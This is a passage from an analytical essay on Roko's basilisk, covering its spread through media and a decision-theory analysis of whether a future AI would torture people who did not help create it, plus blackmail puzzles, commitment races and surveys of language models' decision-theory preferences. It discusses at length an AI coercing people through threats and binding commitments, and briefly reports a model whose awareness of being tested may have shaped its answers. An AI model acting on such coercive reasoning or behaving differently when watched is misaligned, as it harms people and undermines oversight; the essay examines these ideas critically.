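The idea reached a much larger public on 17 July 2014, when the magazine Slate published David Auerbach's article "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time". Auerbach wrote that Yudkowsky censored the basilisk because he thought the idea was dangerous, not because he thought the basilisk would ever exist. Yudkowsky gave a similar account on Reddit a few weeks later.

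Auerbach was less careful about everybody else. He described the danger as facing people committed to timeless decision theory, rather than donors who held money back, and asserted that at least some LessWrong members believed everything the argument required. Bensinger complained that Auerbach never said how many did, or how he knew. Auerbach also described the victim as agreeing to a "two-box deal" with the basilisk, although timeless decision theory is known for recommending one box.

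### A joke on xkcd

On 21 November 2014 the webcomic xkcd published a strip about the AI-box experiment. In the strip, the superintelligence wants to stay in its box. Roko's basilisk appears only in the text shown when a reader hovers over the picture, where the cartoonist, Randall Munroe, says he is working on an AI that will torment everyone who failed to make fun of people who worry about the basilisk.

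Yudkowsky responded on Reddit with a long comment attacking RationalWiki. According to users in the LessWrong thread *xkcd on the AI box experiment*, the Reddit moderators removed the comment, pointed out that the xkcd comic had not mentioned RationalWiki, and told him to keep his vendetta out of their forum. They later restored an edited version. One LessWrong user said it was obvious even without hindsight that twelve paragraphs about a website no one had brought up were poor damage control.

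People in the same thread also argued about Yudkowsky's bans from LessWrong's Facebook group. Some months earlier, he had banned a number of people without warning, including several who had taken part in discussions of the Slate article. He explained that he had been removing everybody who made more than one stupid comment, and that people mocking the basilisk were only some of them, though he considered them a legitimate target. One banned user asked what his stupid comment had been. Other users tried to lighten the mood, and one proposed that MIRI sell plush basilisks to raise money.

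### Grimes, Musk and television

In 2015 the Canadian musician Grimes put a character called Rococo Basilisk in the video for her song "Flesh Without Blood". She described the character as doomed to eternal torture by an artificial intelligence, but also a bit like Marie Antoinette. This makes the basilisk the victim rather than the torturer it is in most versions of the story.

Three years later Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, thought of the same pun on "Rococo" and found that Grimes had already made it. He wrote to her about it, and in May 2018 they appeared together at the Met Gala in New York. Roko had mentioned Musk by name in the original post. News of the romance introduced the basilisk to people who had no interest in decision theory, and journalists had to explain it in a few lines. The Conversation described an AI that discourages rebellion by torturing people who opposed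 or resisted its creation, but the people threatened in Roko's version had done neither.

Grimes returned to the subject in November 2018 with the song "We Appreciate Power". According to its press release, listening to the song would make future AI overlords less likely to delete the listener's offspring.

The television comedy *Silicon Valley* used the argument in the same year. The programmer Gilfoyle agrees to work on a new AI because he expects AIs to take power and punish those who did not help. Roko had rejected the conclusion that people should help build such an AI, but the episode presents it as the point of the thought experiment.

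A 2025 episode of the technology anthology series *Black Mirror*, "Plaything", refers to the basilisk. Two earlier episodes had shown people tormenting digital copies of others, though for reasons unrelated to bringing about an AI.

### The basilisk as an accusation

By 2020, according to Freethought Blogs, the basilisk had become mostly a meme for making fun of LessWrong or of technology enthusiasts in general. Many retellings rely on the quotation in capitals, and some reproduce it incorrectly. IFLScience prints Roko's sentence about the nightmares as the opening of Yudkowsky's reply, so Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, appears to vouch for the frightened colleague. He was actually quoting Roko, whom he then called an idiot.

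In July 2025 the New York Times mentioned the basilisk in a report on Ziz LaSota, the central figure in a group known as the Zizians. She had written that she came to believe a coalition of unfriendly AIs would torture her if she kept trying to save the world. This nearly reverses Roko's argument, in which a friendly AI punishes people for doing too little to save it.

Writers in 2026 have used the story against opposite sides of the dispute about AI. West Coast Stat Views brings it up to discredit Yudkowsky as co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that warns against building superintelligence. It calls the basilisk a "belief" that comes from his website. Defector's *What If We Could Have A Future?* turns the story against people who build AI. Albert Burneko wrote it in response to two Anthropic engineers who had written that AI might kill everyone within about a decade.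 In his telling, the AI punishes anyone who foresaw it and either worked to prevent it or refused to take part, and may punish their descendants too.

Burneko complains that the basilisk leads people to treat a terrible future as settled and adjust to it, when they could decide together not to allow it. This is a fair criticism of the popular version, but not of Roko, who was asking for a different AI design.

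## Would the AI have any reason to carry out the punishment?

Most of the LessWrong users who rejected Roko's argument in 2010 objected that the AI would have no reason to carry out the punishment once it existed. By then, the people of 2010 would have either helped or not. Punishing those who didn't could not make the AI arrive any earlier, and it would take resources that the AI could use for something else. Yudkowsky called this the "most blatant obstacle" to the basilisk on Reddit in 2014.

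If the AI follows causal decision theory, the objection is decisive. The AI would already have whatever help people gave, and punishing anyone would only use up resources. Courts punish past crimes partly to deter future ones, and a causal AI might do the same if it still wanted something from people. But the basilisk's demand is that people help to create it, and by then it already exists. Nor would it need to punish people to keep a reputation for carrying out its threats, because it never made this threat.

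A causal AI also wouldn't rewrite itself into one that punishes. Soares and Fallenstein studied a related case they call retro blackmail. A researcher can release a virus that will cost the researcher and a wealthy AI $150 million each, unless the AI pays $100 million to have it switched off. The researcher has already studied the AI's original code, and releases the virus only if confident that the AI will pay. Before that happens, the AI can rewrite itself to refuse all such demands. A causal AI doesn't, because the researcher's prediction is based on the original code and the AI can't change what the researcher saw. In Roko's scenario the AI makes the threat instead of receiving it, but the same reasoning applies. Any predictions that people made in 2010 came before the rewrite, so a causal AI would gain nothing by rewriting itself.

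### Alice and Bob

The best reply to this objection is a story about two agents. Alice has the complete source code of Bob, a program that somebody will run years from now. She reads it and finds that Bob will do things she likes if she leaves him a large sum of money, and things she hates if she doesn't. If she is certain that somebody will run him, she has a reason to leave the money, even though Bob doesn't exist yet and has never sent her a message.

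Alice also learns from Bob's code which decision theory he follows. If he is a causal decision theorist, she can see that he will treat her choice as settled and leave her alone, so she keeps her money. If he follows a logical decision theory, he can reason that Alice runs through his decision procedure when she traces his code. She has therefore already seen whatever he decides, just as the calculator on Mars shows the same number as the one on Venus. If he decides to punish her, that decision determines that she foresaw the punishment.

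The argument that the future can't affect the past is therefore not enough to dismiss the basilisk. Yudkowsky conceded on Reddit that most of the theories that let rational players cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma played only once also cast doubt on this obvious objection.

*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) calls what Bob does a "costless commitment." The man in the desert makes the same kind of commitment if he follows functional decision theory. The commitment works better the more accurately the other party predicts the agent, and Alice predicts Bob perfectly because she has his code. Roko's readers had no code to look at, so whether the threat could still be worth carrying out depends on how closely their behavior was tied to the AI's real policy. Simple algebra gives the minimum connection needed.

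### What a punishment has to earn

Suppose the AI compares two policies, punishing everyone who knew about it and did not help, and punishing nobody. Four quantities matter:

- *b* is the value to the AI of one person's help.
- *c* is the cost to the AI of one punishment.
- *p* is the share of people who help if the AI's policy is to punish.
- *d* is the part of *p* that depends on the AI's real policy. It is the share who help if the AI is one that will punish, minus the share who would help if it were one that will not.

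For each person who knew, the policy gains *d* × *b* on average in extra help and costs (1 − *p*) × *c* in punishments. It pays only if:

*d* × *b* > (1 − *p*) × *c*

Suppose the AI gains 1,000 times as much from one person's help as it loses by punishing one person, so that *b* = 1,000 and *c* = 1, and that 1% of people comply. Then *d* must exceed 0.99 ÷ 1,000, or about 0.001. Out of 100,000 people who knew, 1,000 help and the AI punishes the other 99,000, losing 99,000 units. It recovers this loss if 99 of the helpers acted because of the policy, even if the other 901 would have helped anyway.

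The objection that punishing people would take too many resources is weak on its own. An AI with the resources of a whole solar system could probably torment one person using a tiny fraction of them. One person's help might also matter a great deal to an AI that wants to save lives. If 150,000 people die every day, somebody whose work makes the AI arrive one minute sooner saves about 104 of them. The AI could use even fewer resources by punishing a random one in ten of the people who didn't help, if a 10% chance of punishment was frightening enough.

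This has a limit because the threat can't have moved more people than actually helped, so *d* can never be larger than *p*. If only 1% help, then even if all of them did it out of fear, punishing someone is worthwhile only if the AI loses less by it than about 1/99 of what it gains from a helper. Billions of subjective years of torture, as in Chivers's retelling, might take too many resources.

### Why a bluff works as well

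The problem is that *d* counts only people whose behavior depends on what the AI will really do, and Roko's readers learned about the punishment from his post. A reader who gave money because the post frightened her would have been just as frightened if the AI that eventually arrived had turned out to be harmless, so her donation adds to *p* but not to *d*.

Suppose that all 1,000 helpers in the example gave out of fear, and that their fear had nothing to do with the AI's real policy. The sums for the AI are then:

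| | It punishes | It does not punish |
|---|---|---|
| People who helped | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Value of their help | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Cost of punishing the other 99,000 | 99,000 | 0 |
| Total | 901,000 | 1,000,000 |

The AI does better if it punishes nobody. It doesn't even have to do the bluffing, because frightened people have already done it.

Yudkowsky thought this was a more serious obstacle than the obvious one. He compared it to the prisoner's dilemma, in which a player does best by defecting while the other player cooperates, expecting cooperation in return. For the basilisk, defecting means letting people believe in the torture without spending the resources to carry it out. A person could rule this out only by knowing a great deal about the AI. In 2010 Yudkowsky doubted that anyone knew enough to be blackmailed, and by 2014 he thought nobody could get into that position even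 if they tried. He also asked why anybody would try.

A defender of the basilisk might answer that the threshold for *d* was very low, so a rough idea of the AI's policy could be enough. A simple example gives this some support. Suppose that 2% of people would help if they expected punishment and none would otherwise, and that half of that 2% expect it from an AI that will in fact punish. Compliance is then 1%, as before. The threat is worthwhile for the AI as long as fewer than about 45% of them would expect punishment from an AI that will not carry it out, which is a difference of only about five percentage points.

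But even five points is hard to get. People in 2010 would have to expect different things depending on what the AI was going to decide, even though they read the same blog post either way. A shared cause wouldn't be enough. If the AI's builders and Roko's readers had grown up on the same horror stories, cruel AIs and frightened donors might be correlated, but only in the way that smoking and cancer are when a lesion causes both. The AI could not get more donations by deciding to be cruel unless people's guesses came from following its reasoning, at least approximately.

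Nobody can calculate how closely a human guess about a superhuman mind depends on what that mind decides, which is an example of the open problem that Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge in their theory. The claim that *d* is close to zero is therefore a judgment. The evidence for it is good, because people have no access to the AI's code and could not follow its reasoning if they did.

Better predictions might not help the AI anyway. Roko thought he could foresee a punisher, and he responded by asking for a different design. If people could tell in advance which AIs would torture them, many would avoid building those AIs. For an AI that people could read as easily as Alice reads Bob, *d* might well be negative.

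### Could the AI make the threat real anyway?

A superintelligence might be able to reconstruct what every person in 2010 was thinking. It is tempting to suppose that this makes up for their ignorance of it, since Newcomb's predictor also knows far more about the chooser than the chooser knows about her. But an agent's policy can influence only somebody who predicts that agent:

| Case | Who predicts whom | Whose policy has influence |
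|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | The predictor predicts the chooser | The chooser's |
| The man in the desert | The driver predicts the man | The man's |
| Alice and Bob | Alice predicts Bob | Bob's |
| An AI that reconstructs people of 2010 | The AI predicts the people | The people's |

An AI that understands people perfectly knows exactly who helped and why, but this gives it no influence over them, because their choices still depend on their own picture of the AI, however crude. If anything, its knowledge gives people influence over the AI.

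Builders could avoid this problem by writing the punishment into the AI's goals. The AI would then punish people whatever decision theory it followed, and if the builders published the code, people could check that the threat was real. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes a more general danger. The ability to make binding commitments would help AI agents trust one another, but it would also make their threats more believable. Ransomware, for instance, would work better if hackers could guarantee to restore the victim's files after payment. Such guarantees are convincing only to the extent that humans can't cancel them, so people who make them have a reason to give AI more control.

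The builders of such an AI would be making an ordinary threat against other living people, with a machine to carry out the punishment, and this needs no acausal reasoning. To make the threat credible, they would have to prove that the published code was what they were going to run, and bind themselves not to delete the punishment once they had the help they wanted. They would also have to announce the threat for it to influence anyone, and could then expect the mob with pitchforks that David Gerard predicted. Still, somebody might believe in the basilisk firmly enough to build one in the hope of being spared. Roko's argument would then have led to the punishment it describes, but only because someone had mistakenly accepted it.

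The last possibility is an AI that values keeping its word. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) considers why an AI might change its own values to get better results in negotiations. If two agents must agree on how to split $100 or both get nothing, an agent that has made itself unwilling to accept less than $80 may get $80 from an ordinary opponent. Two such agents would both get nothing. An AI might similarly make itself want to carry out its threats so that its victims would believe them.

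Changing itself to always carry out its threats would help an AI only if its victims could see the change before they decided. The basilisk's targets decide before there is an AI to change. Nor would the AI be keeping its word by punishing them, because it promised nothing in 2010. Roko described a threat that it might make, and even a scrupulously honest agent has no duty to carry out threats that a stranger has made in its name. Somebody could build an AI that likes punishing people who didn't help create it. That AI would punish them whether or not the threat had ever influenced anyone, and nothing in Roko's argument makes such an AI more likely than one with any other unusual preference.

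### Would a benevolent AI do it?

Benevolence makes punishment much more expensive, because a benevolent AI has to count the suffering of the people it punishes. Let *h* be the weight that it gives to one victim's suffering. The condition becomes:

*d* × *b* > (1 − *p*) × (*c* + *h*)

If 1% of people help, all of them because of the AI's real policy, then *b* must be more than 99 times as large as *c* + *h*. Each helper must do more good than the AI does harm by punishing 99 people. Someone who makes the AI arrive a minute sooner saves about 104 lives, so the AI would be weighing 104 early deaths against 99 people in "a living hell". A utilitarian who thinks long torture is much worse than an early death would refuse to punish them. If each helper made the AI arrive a whole day sooner, the AI would be weighing 150,000 lives against 99 victims, and a strict utilitarian would have to approve,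 provided the threat really caused the help.

Utilitarian benevolence therefore does not rule out punishment in principle, but it gives the AI even more reason to bluff. An AI that cares about nobody loses only some computing power by carrying out a pointless punishment, while a benevolent one would also care about the enormous suffering it caused, which it could have avoided without losing any of the lives already saved.

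An AI that followed coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) would have further reasons not to carry out the punishment. Yudkowsky thought it obvious that no such AI would torture anyone over Roko's idea, and has objected that torture and blackmail go against common human values. Nobody has worked out what humanity's improved wishes would be, so his confidence can't be checked, and there is some reason to doubt it, since many people have believed in gods who punish forever. But CEV would require humanity to agree, after long reflection, to torture people only for giving too little to a cause, which is hard to imagine.

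Later versions of the basilisk don't assume that the AI is benevolent, only that it has some goal it can pursue better by existing. The victims' suffering then no longer counts against punishing them, and the first inequality applies again, as does the objection that people can't see the AI's real policy. These versions also lose Roko's excuse for the punishment, that it would save more people than it hurt.

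### Which decision theory do AI systems favour?

An AI that follows causal decision theory would never carry out the threat, so it would be useful to know which decision theory a superintelligence will follow. Researchers have begun to ask language models about this. A strong preference for functional decision theory would remove only the first objection, since an AI that follows it would still have no reason to punish people who could not predict its behavior.

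Much of this research compares causal decision theory with evidential decision theory, which recommends the act that would be the best news about how things will turn out. Evidential decision theory, like functional decision theory, favours taking one box in Newcomb's problem. The main test is DTBench, and Oesterheld wrote most of its questions. According to Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress, 407 of the questions have correct answers and test whether a model understands the theories. Another 130 have no correct answer and test which theory the model prefers.

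AI systems now do very well on the first set. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 answered 98% correctly, compared with the 40% expected from guessing. On the second set, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5, shows that the company's models agree more with evidential decision theory when they understand the subject better and when they have more computation to answer with.

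That may be a side effect of a preference for functional decision theory, which gives the same answer as evidential decision theory to most of the questions. Anthropic looked at 102 transcripts in which Mythos 5 had explicitly worked out what functional decision theory or a related theory would recommend. In 90 of them, it concluded that this theory agreed with evidential decision theory, and it always chose the shared answer. In the other 12, it concluded that the theories disagreed, and it sided with functional decision theory in ten. These were the model's own conclusions about what each theory recommends, and no expert had labelled the questions for functional decision theory.

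In one question about blackmail, a perfect predictor sends an agent a letter demanding $100 million in just two cases: if there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or if there is a scandal, which will cost $150 million, and the agent will refuse. Evidential decision theory recommends paying, because paying is a sign that there is no scandal. Causal and functional decision theory recommend refusing, because paying does nothing to prevent a scandal. Mythos 5 chose to refuse. But it also recognised the puzzle from Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, recalled the answer they defend, and noted that the "expected answer" was no, so its choice could reflect familiarity with the paper. Anthropic acknowledges that the model's awareness of being tested may also have influenced the result.

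Less formal tests suggest the same thing. In *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder*, seven leading models from early 2026, including ChatGPT 5.2, Gemini 3 and DeepSeek V3.2, all took one box in Newcomb's problem. It builds on an earlier post, *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing*, which warns that the reasons a model gives may not be its real ones and that different wording might change the answers. Some questions also measure more than one thing. In an example from a commenter on *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a programmer asks an AI assistant whether her machine-learning program will behave as she wants. The assistant notices that the program will produce an agent inclined towards causal decision theory, and the question is whether it must warn her. Claude Opus 4.7 answered no four times out of four. This counts as a causal answer, although a model could easily say no for reasons unrelated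 to decision theory.

Training can also change these preferences, as *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* shows. Researchers trained Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, by having it play against copies of itself. Each answer earned the points it would get on average against the model's other answers to the same prompt. Defecting could never score below the group's average, so the training rewarded defection and the causal reasoning that led to it.

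After 70 training steps, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely as before to say that causal decision theory was correct, even in abstract discussion. On DTBench, 24 of its answers moved from the evidential side to the causal side, and two moved the other way. Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which did not have this training, each chose functional decision theory 100 times out of 100. The researchers designed the games to produce the effect cheaply, and they think a company is very unlikely to train a model on anything so close to a prisoner's dilemma between copies. They expect that more ordinary multi-agent training could push models in the same direction, perhaps much more weakly, and that developers might easily override this effect by training for the theory they prefer.

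## Should someone who takes the threat seriously give in?

Someone who still thinks the AI might punish her can give in, which in Roko's version means handing over all of her disposable income, or she can refuse. In 2010 Yudkowsky advised refusing every acausal threat and accepting every acausal trade that benefits both sides.

The case for refusing is that a threatener gets what he wants only if his target complies. If he foresees that she will refuse, he gains nothing by threatening her and may be worse off if he carries out the threat. Giving in therefore gives other people a good reason to threaten her, which she can remove by always refusing. Trades are different because she benefits when people foresee that she will accept. The man in the desert, for example, would die there if the driver expected him to turn down every deal.

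The same reasoning applies to Alice and Bob. If Alice keeps her money whatever is in Bob's code, he gains nothing by being a punisher. If everyone acted like Alice, *d* would be zero, because nobody's help would depend on the AI's real policy.

Refusing to give in protects someone only if the AI knows that they would have refused. An AI that could reconstruct everyone alive in 2010 would know this. It would then have no use for punishment, because threatening the refusers would be pointless and anyone the threat could sway would already have complied.

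### Mechanical blackmail

Yudkowsky and Soares work through a case called mechanical blackmail. A blackmailer has information that incriminates both her and her target, and she has written a program that will publish it, at a cost of $1,000,000 to each of them. Once she starts the program, only the target can stop it, by sending her $1,000 within 24 hours. The blackmailer predicts people perfectly and starts the program only if she foresees the target will pay. The target then receives a letter saying the program is running.

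A causal decision theorist pays because the program is already running, so she loses either $1,000 by paying or $1,000,000 by refusing. An evidential decision theorist also pays because, once the letter has come, learning that she has paid is much better news than learning that she has refused. The blackmailer can foresee this, so she knows she can safely blackmail either of them. Both would have done better as the kind of person who refuses, and both would gladly have paid beforehand to bind themselves to refusing.

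Someone who follows functional decision theory compares what would happen if her reasoning led her to pay with what would happen if it led her to refuse. If it led her to pay, the blackmailer would foresee this and start the program, and she would lose $1,000. She would lose nothing if it led her to refuse, because the blackmailer would foresee that and not start the program. So she refuses, and she would refuse even after receiving the letter, though she would never receive it if the blackmailer were a perfect predictor.

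The blackmailer gains $1,000 if the target pays and loses $1,000,000 if the target refuses. If she cared only about her average return, she would have to be more than 99.9% sure that the target would pay before she started the program, so even a slight doubt would deter her.

### When refusing costs more than paying

No real predictor is perfect, and some threateners don't bother to predict anyone. They may be spiteful or careless, or they may send the same letter to everybody. Let *e* be the chance that someone who refuses gets the letter anyway. If a person who pays always gets it, the average costs are:

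- paying: $1,000
- refusing: *e* × $1,000,000

Refusing is better only while *e* is below 0.001. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of a blackmailer who wrongly expects payment with probability 0.0009. Refusing then costs $900 on average, so a functional decision theorist still refuses, even when she knows the blackmailer has misjudged her. They add that she would pay if the chance of error were 0.011%, but this looks like a slip for 0.11%, since refusing would cost only $110 on average at 0.011% and $1,100 at 0.11%.

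So under functional decision theory, people should refuse a threat only when refusing will deter enough threateners, which makes "never give in" a stricter rule than the theory supports. Yudkowsky and Soares also assume that the blackmailer asks only once, but a blackmailer who has found someone willing to pay may well come back. If she collected ten payments, the total would be $10,000, and refusing would be better for any *e* below 0.01. In Roko's scenario, the AI demands all of a donor's disposable income, presumably every year.

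The larger the threatened harm, the stronger the case for paying. In general, refusing a single demand is better while *e* is smaller than the loss from paying divided by the loss from the punishment. If a reader thinks the punishment would be a billion times worse than losing her money, refusing is better only if fewer than one in a billion such AIs would punish her regardless. She can't get that number from decision theory, because it depends on which AIs are likely to exist and on whether paying would protect her from the ones that punish people for reasons of their own.

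### Retro blackmail

Retro blackmail is harder, because the AI can rewrite itself only after the researcher has studied its original code. An AI that follows causal decision theory won't rewrite itself to refuse, and Soares and Fallenstein add that it might even pay up to $49 million to avoid the rewrite.

That sounds mad, but it follows from treating the researcher's prediction as settled. Suppose the AI is certain the researcher predicted it would pay, and that the virus is therefore coming. If it keeps its present code, it will pay $100 million. If it accepts the rewrite, it will refuse and lose $150 million. The rewrite then seems to make it $50 million worse off, so paying $49 million to avoid it looks worthwhile. An AI that did not treat the prediction as settled would accept the rewrite, the researcher would have foreseen this from the original code, and there would be no virus.

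Soares and Fallenstein think the repair takes two changes. The first is to choose a policy before looking at what has happened, and then stick to it. That is enough in a simpler version of the case, where an AI that asks "what should an AI like me do if someone releases a virus?" sees that it should refuse. It isn't enough for retro blackmail, because the AI still treats the old code in the researcher's hands as somebody else's. The second is for the AI to treat its choice as the output of a computation that the researcher has also worked through. Updateless decision theory, an earlier relative of functional decision theory, combines the two. But the second change requires an account of what would be true if a computation had a different output, and Soares and Fallenstein had only partial attempts at one.

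They say little about how an evidential AI would handle retro blackmail, except that it has a similar instability. Its special weakness is for letters like the one about the scandal. In their version the chance of a scandal is 0.4%. An AI that would pay gets the letter whenever there is no scandal, and loses on average:

0.996 × $100 million + 0.004 × $150 million = $100.2 million

An AI that would refuse loses only the second part, 0.004 × $150 million, or $600,000, while the evidential AI gives up nearly $100 million in return for good news.

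| | Causal | Evidential | Functional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical blackmail | Pays | Pays | Refuses |
| Retro blackmail | Pays, and won't rewrite itself | Similar instability, not worked out in detail | Refuses |
| Letter about the scandal | Refuses | Pays | Refuses |

The basilisk's target is in a better position than the AI in retro blackmail because nobody has studied her code yet. The superintelligence would study her later, from whatever records she leaves, so her decision now can causally affect what it finds. Even a causal decision theorist would therefore have a reason to become someone who refuses, if she expected an AI to look for people it could have threatened.

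### Is it rational to refuse once the threat has arrived?

Most academic decision theorists who have written about functional decision theory reject it, and blackmail is one of the main reasons. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed the paper by Yudkowsky and Soares for a journal and recommended major revisions, and the editors rejected the paper. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz imagines that you have done something that would ruin you if it came out, and that a blackmailer will keep quiet for a single payment of $1. He stipulates that the blackmailer is extremely reliable but not infallible, and that you will never face anything like this again. He thinks you would be insane not to pay. People who refuse may rarely get blackmailed, but he points out that you already have been, so refusing can't prevent it.

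Schwarz admits that this isn't much of an argument against somebody who has the opposite intuition. He has a better argument against the claim that functional decision theorists do better. Suppose a man is deciding whether to have children. He knows that having them would make him miserable, but he thinks his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If following the theory meant not having children, he would probably never have been born, and he would rather exist and be miserable than not exist. So under the theory he should have children, and he ends up with a worse life than a causal decision theorist would.

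William MacAskill, a philosopher at Oxford, describes a choice between two open boxes in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). You must take one. The left box contains a bomb that will burn you slowly to death. The right box is empty, and taking it costs $100. A predictor who died long ago simulated you to see what you would do, and put the bomb in the left box only if she expected you to take the right one. She is wrong once in a trillion trillion times, and she left a note saying that she expected you to take the right box. You are also the last person in the universe, so your choice can't affect your reputation.

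Under functional decision theory, you should take the left box even with the bomb in it. If your reasoning leads to that choice, the predictor would almost certainly have foreseen it and left the box empty, saving you $100. The chance of burning is only 10⁻²⁴, so on this theory you should go left unless avoiding the fire is worth more than $10²⁶ to you. MacAskill thinks this breaks the very basic rule that if you know exactly what each act will bring you, you should choose the one that brings you the most.

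Abram Demski, who had commented on a draft of the critique, defended the theory. He compared someone who complains about the bomb to a gambler who accepts a bet with odds of a trillion trillion to one in his favour, loses, and then calls it a bad bet. In his view, the right time to judge a policy is before anyone knows the outcome. Soares and Fallenstein similarly argue that an AI that sees the virus should act as if it can't tell whether the virus is real or the researcher is only imagining how the AI would respond to it.

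I doubt either side can win this argument with more examples, and Schwarz seems to agree. But they disagree about less than it seems. MacAskill accepts that it may be best to *be* someone who refuses blackmail, and denies only that refusing is the right act once the blackmail has happened. Schwarz accepts that people who refuse get fewer threats, but points out that an agent can refuse without following functional decision theory. He would rather build a causal decision theorist with enough pride to prefer ruin to submission. That agent would also refuse, so blackmailers would leave it alone too.

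A second complaint is that it is unclear what functional decision theory recommends. MacAskill points out that a predictor in Newcomb's problem can do better than chance without reproducing anyone's reasoning, for example by knowing only that Scots tend to take one box and the English two. The theory seems to treat this as mere correlation, like the correlation between smoking and cancer when a lesion causes both. The same would apply to a blackmailer who writes to everybody in a town where people usually pay. A resident's refusal would not deter him from targeting her, so the theory would presumably tell her to pay.

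The blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog took this further in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026). Predictors hardly ever run an exact copy of the person they are predicting. In the usual case, applying the theory requires knowing how one computation would have come out if a different one had come out differently, and he thinks there is no fact about this. He also reports that no academic decision theorist accepts the theory. Levinstein and Soares presented it in the *Journal of Philosophy* in *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2020), but according to the blogger, Levinstein doesn't hold it himself.

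These objections weaken the theory more than they weaken the advice about the basilisk. In Schwarz's case the blackmailer has already written, and in MacAskill's the bomb is in plain view, but the basilisk's target has received nothing. She doesn't know whether the AI will exist or what it would want, so MacAskill's rule about outcomes that are certain doesn't apply to her. The objection about predictors also weakens the case for the basilisk. If there is no fact about how a superintelligence's decision is tied to a person's rough guess about it, the AI has no acausal influence over that person.

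### Who commits first?

So far, the threatener has adapted to the target. He sees that she will refuse and gives up. But he might instead commit first to carrying out the threat whatever she does, leaving her to adapt to him.

In Stuart Armstrong's LessWrong post of March 2010, a baron threatens to reveal his affair with a countess unless she pays him. The scandal would ruin him too, but if he can truly commit to revealing the affair and she knows this, she pays and he never has to do it. The threat therefore works no matter how much carrying it out would hurt him. The countess could have protected herself by committing first to pay nobody.

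Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, describes what happens when both sides see this. He considers agents who choose only by consequences and don't care whether someone created their options through malice. Such an agent will pay a committed blackmailer as readily as it pays a shopkeeper. Each side therefore wants to commit as early as possible, before it has thought things through, and if both commit to incompatible demands, the result can be disastrous. Kokotajlo worried that people might be creating this situation by building AI and letting it modify itself. In a note added to the post in September 2020, he called the problem one of the most important things to be thinking about.

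In the case of the basilisk, it isn't obvious whether the person or the AI would commit first. The person lives before the AI, so she can decide to refuse before it exists. But if she tries to work out what the AI will do before deciding how to respond, she has let its policy come first, even though it doesn't exist yet. This makes some sense of Yudkowsky's order not to think about such AIs "in sufficient detail". A person who has already decided to refuse doesn't need to work out what such an AI would threaten.

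Yudkowsky's reply to Kokotajlo was that only agents who respond foolishly to commitments get caught in these races. Suppose two people must agree on how to split $10 or both get nothing, and he thinks that $5 each is fair. The other person has irrevocably committed to taking $6. Yudkowsky would accept with a probability of just under 5/6. The other person then gets, on average, slightly less than:

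5/6 × $6 = $5

Demanding $6 is no better than asking for the fair share, however early the demand comes. If the demand were for $8, he would accept with a probability of just under 5/8. If he always accepted the $4, he would get $4, but accepting it five times in six gets him only about $3.33 on average. He gives up the difference so that people who can foresee his response have no reason to be greedy.

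This is a good answer as long as the other side can foresee it and the two sides have similar ideas of what is fair. If the other person sincerely thinks that $6 is fair and won't take less, they will still end up with nothing about one time in six. Kokotajlo has said he is less sure than Yudkowsky that the problem has a good solution, even in theory. Another attempt at a solution, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* ("ASI" is artificial superintelligence), argued that resisting acausal influence would be easy because an agent can simply commit before it simulates anyone else. In April 2025 the author added a note about a potentially fatal flaw in this argument. The remaining proposal is a way to stop a small overlap between two sides' demands from turning into a disaster.

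Nobody has shown that any decision theory is immune to threats. Yudkowsky and Soares say they have not found a fair problem in which functional decision theory does worse than its rivals, where "fair" roughly means that the outcome depends on what people do, not which theory they follow. But they can't define fairness precisely, and they don't know whether their theory is the best one possible. An agent that fixes its policy in advance is also bound by what it believed at the time. If it initially believed that one blackmailer in a hundred ignores predictions, it would commit itself to paying $1,000 whenever someone threatened it with $1,000,000 of damage.

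### Giving threateners something else to aim at

Some researchers have looked for ways to make threats less harmful when they can't prevent them. In 2018, Tobias Baumann described giving an AI a surrogate goal, a pointless goal that its designers add to the ones it was built to pursue. His example was preventing the existence of a platinum sphere of one exact size. If the AI gives preventing the sphere as much weight as preventing human suffering, a threatener can gain as much by threatening to make the sphere as by threatening to torture people. If bargaining fails and he carries out the threat, he makes a sphere instead of torturing anyone.

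This only works if the threatener believes the AI really cares about the sphere and finds the new threat at least as convenient as the old one. The designers also have to make sure that the AI doesn't become an easier target or waste time looking for spheres. Their aim is more modest than refusing, because they accept that someone may carry out a threat and try to make sure that it doesn't matter.

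Surrogate goals offer little to someone who fears the basilisk, because she can't decide to dread a platinum sphere as much as she dreads torture. Pride gives Schwarz's blackmail victim an advantage over most people, but nobody can become that proud just because it would be useful.

### Can people keep to a refusal?

An AI that wants to refuse threats can rewrite its own code to do so, and anyone who can read the code can check that it has. But a person can only decide to refuse, and may later change her mind. A commenter on MacAskill's critique made this point about the bomb case, arguing that people probably couldn't make such a commitment truly binding, even if they tried, without some future technology for altering themselves.

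How much this matters depends on what the threatener loses if the target refuses. Suppose he gains *b* if she pays and loses *c* if he has to carry out the threat, and he cares only about his average return. The threat stops being worthwhile once her chance of refusing is higher than:

*b* / (*b* + *c*)

For the cases so far, this gives:

| Threat | Gain if the target pays | Loss if the target refuses | Chance of refusal that makes it unprofitable |
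|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical blackmail | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | 0.1% |
| The researcher's virus | $100 million | $150 million | 40% |
| An AI that gains 1,000 times as much from help as it loses by punishing | 1,000 units | 1 unit | 99.9% |

A weak-willed person can easily deter the first blackmailer, because she only has to refuse one time in a thousand. But punishment takes a superintelligence few resources, so threatening a thousand people could be worthwhile if even two of them gave in *because of* its policy. On these numbers, a shaky resolution to refuse isn't enough to deter it.

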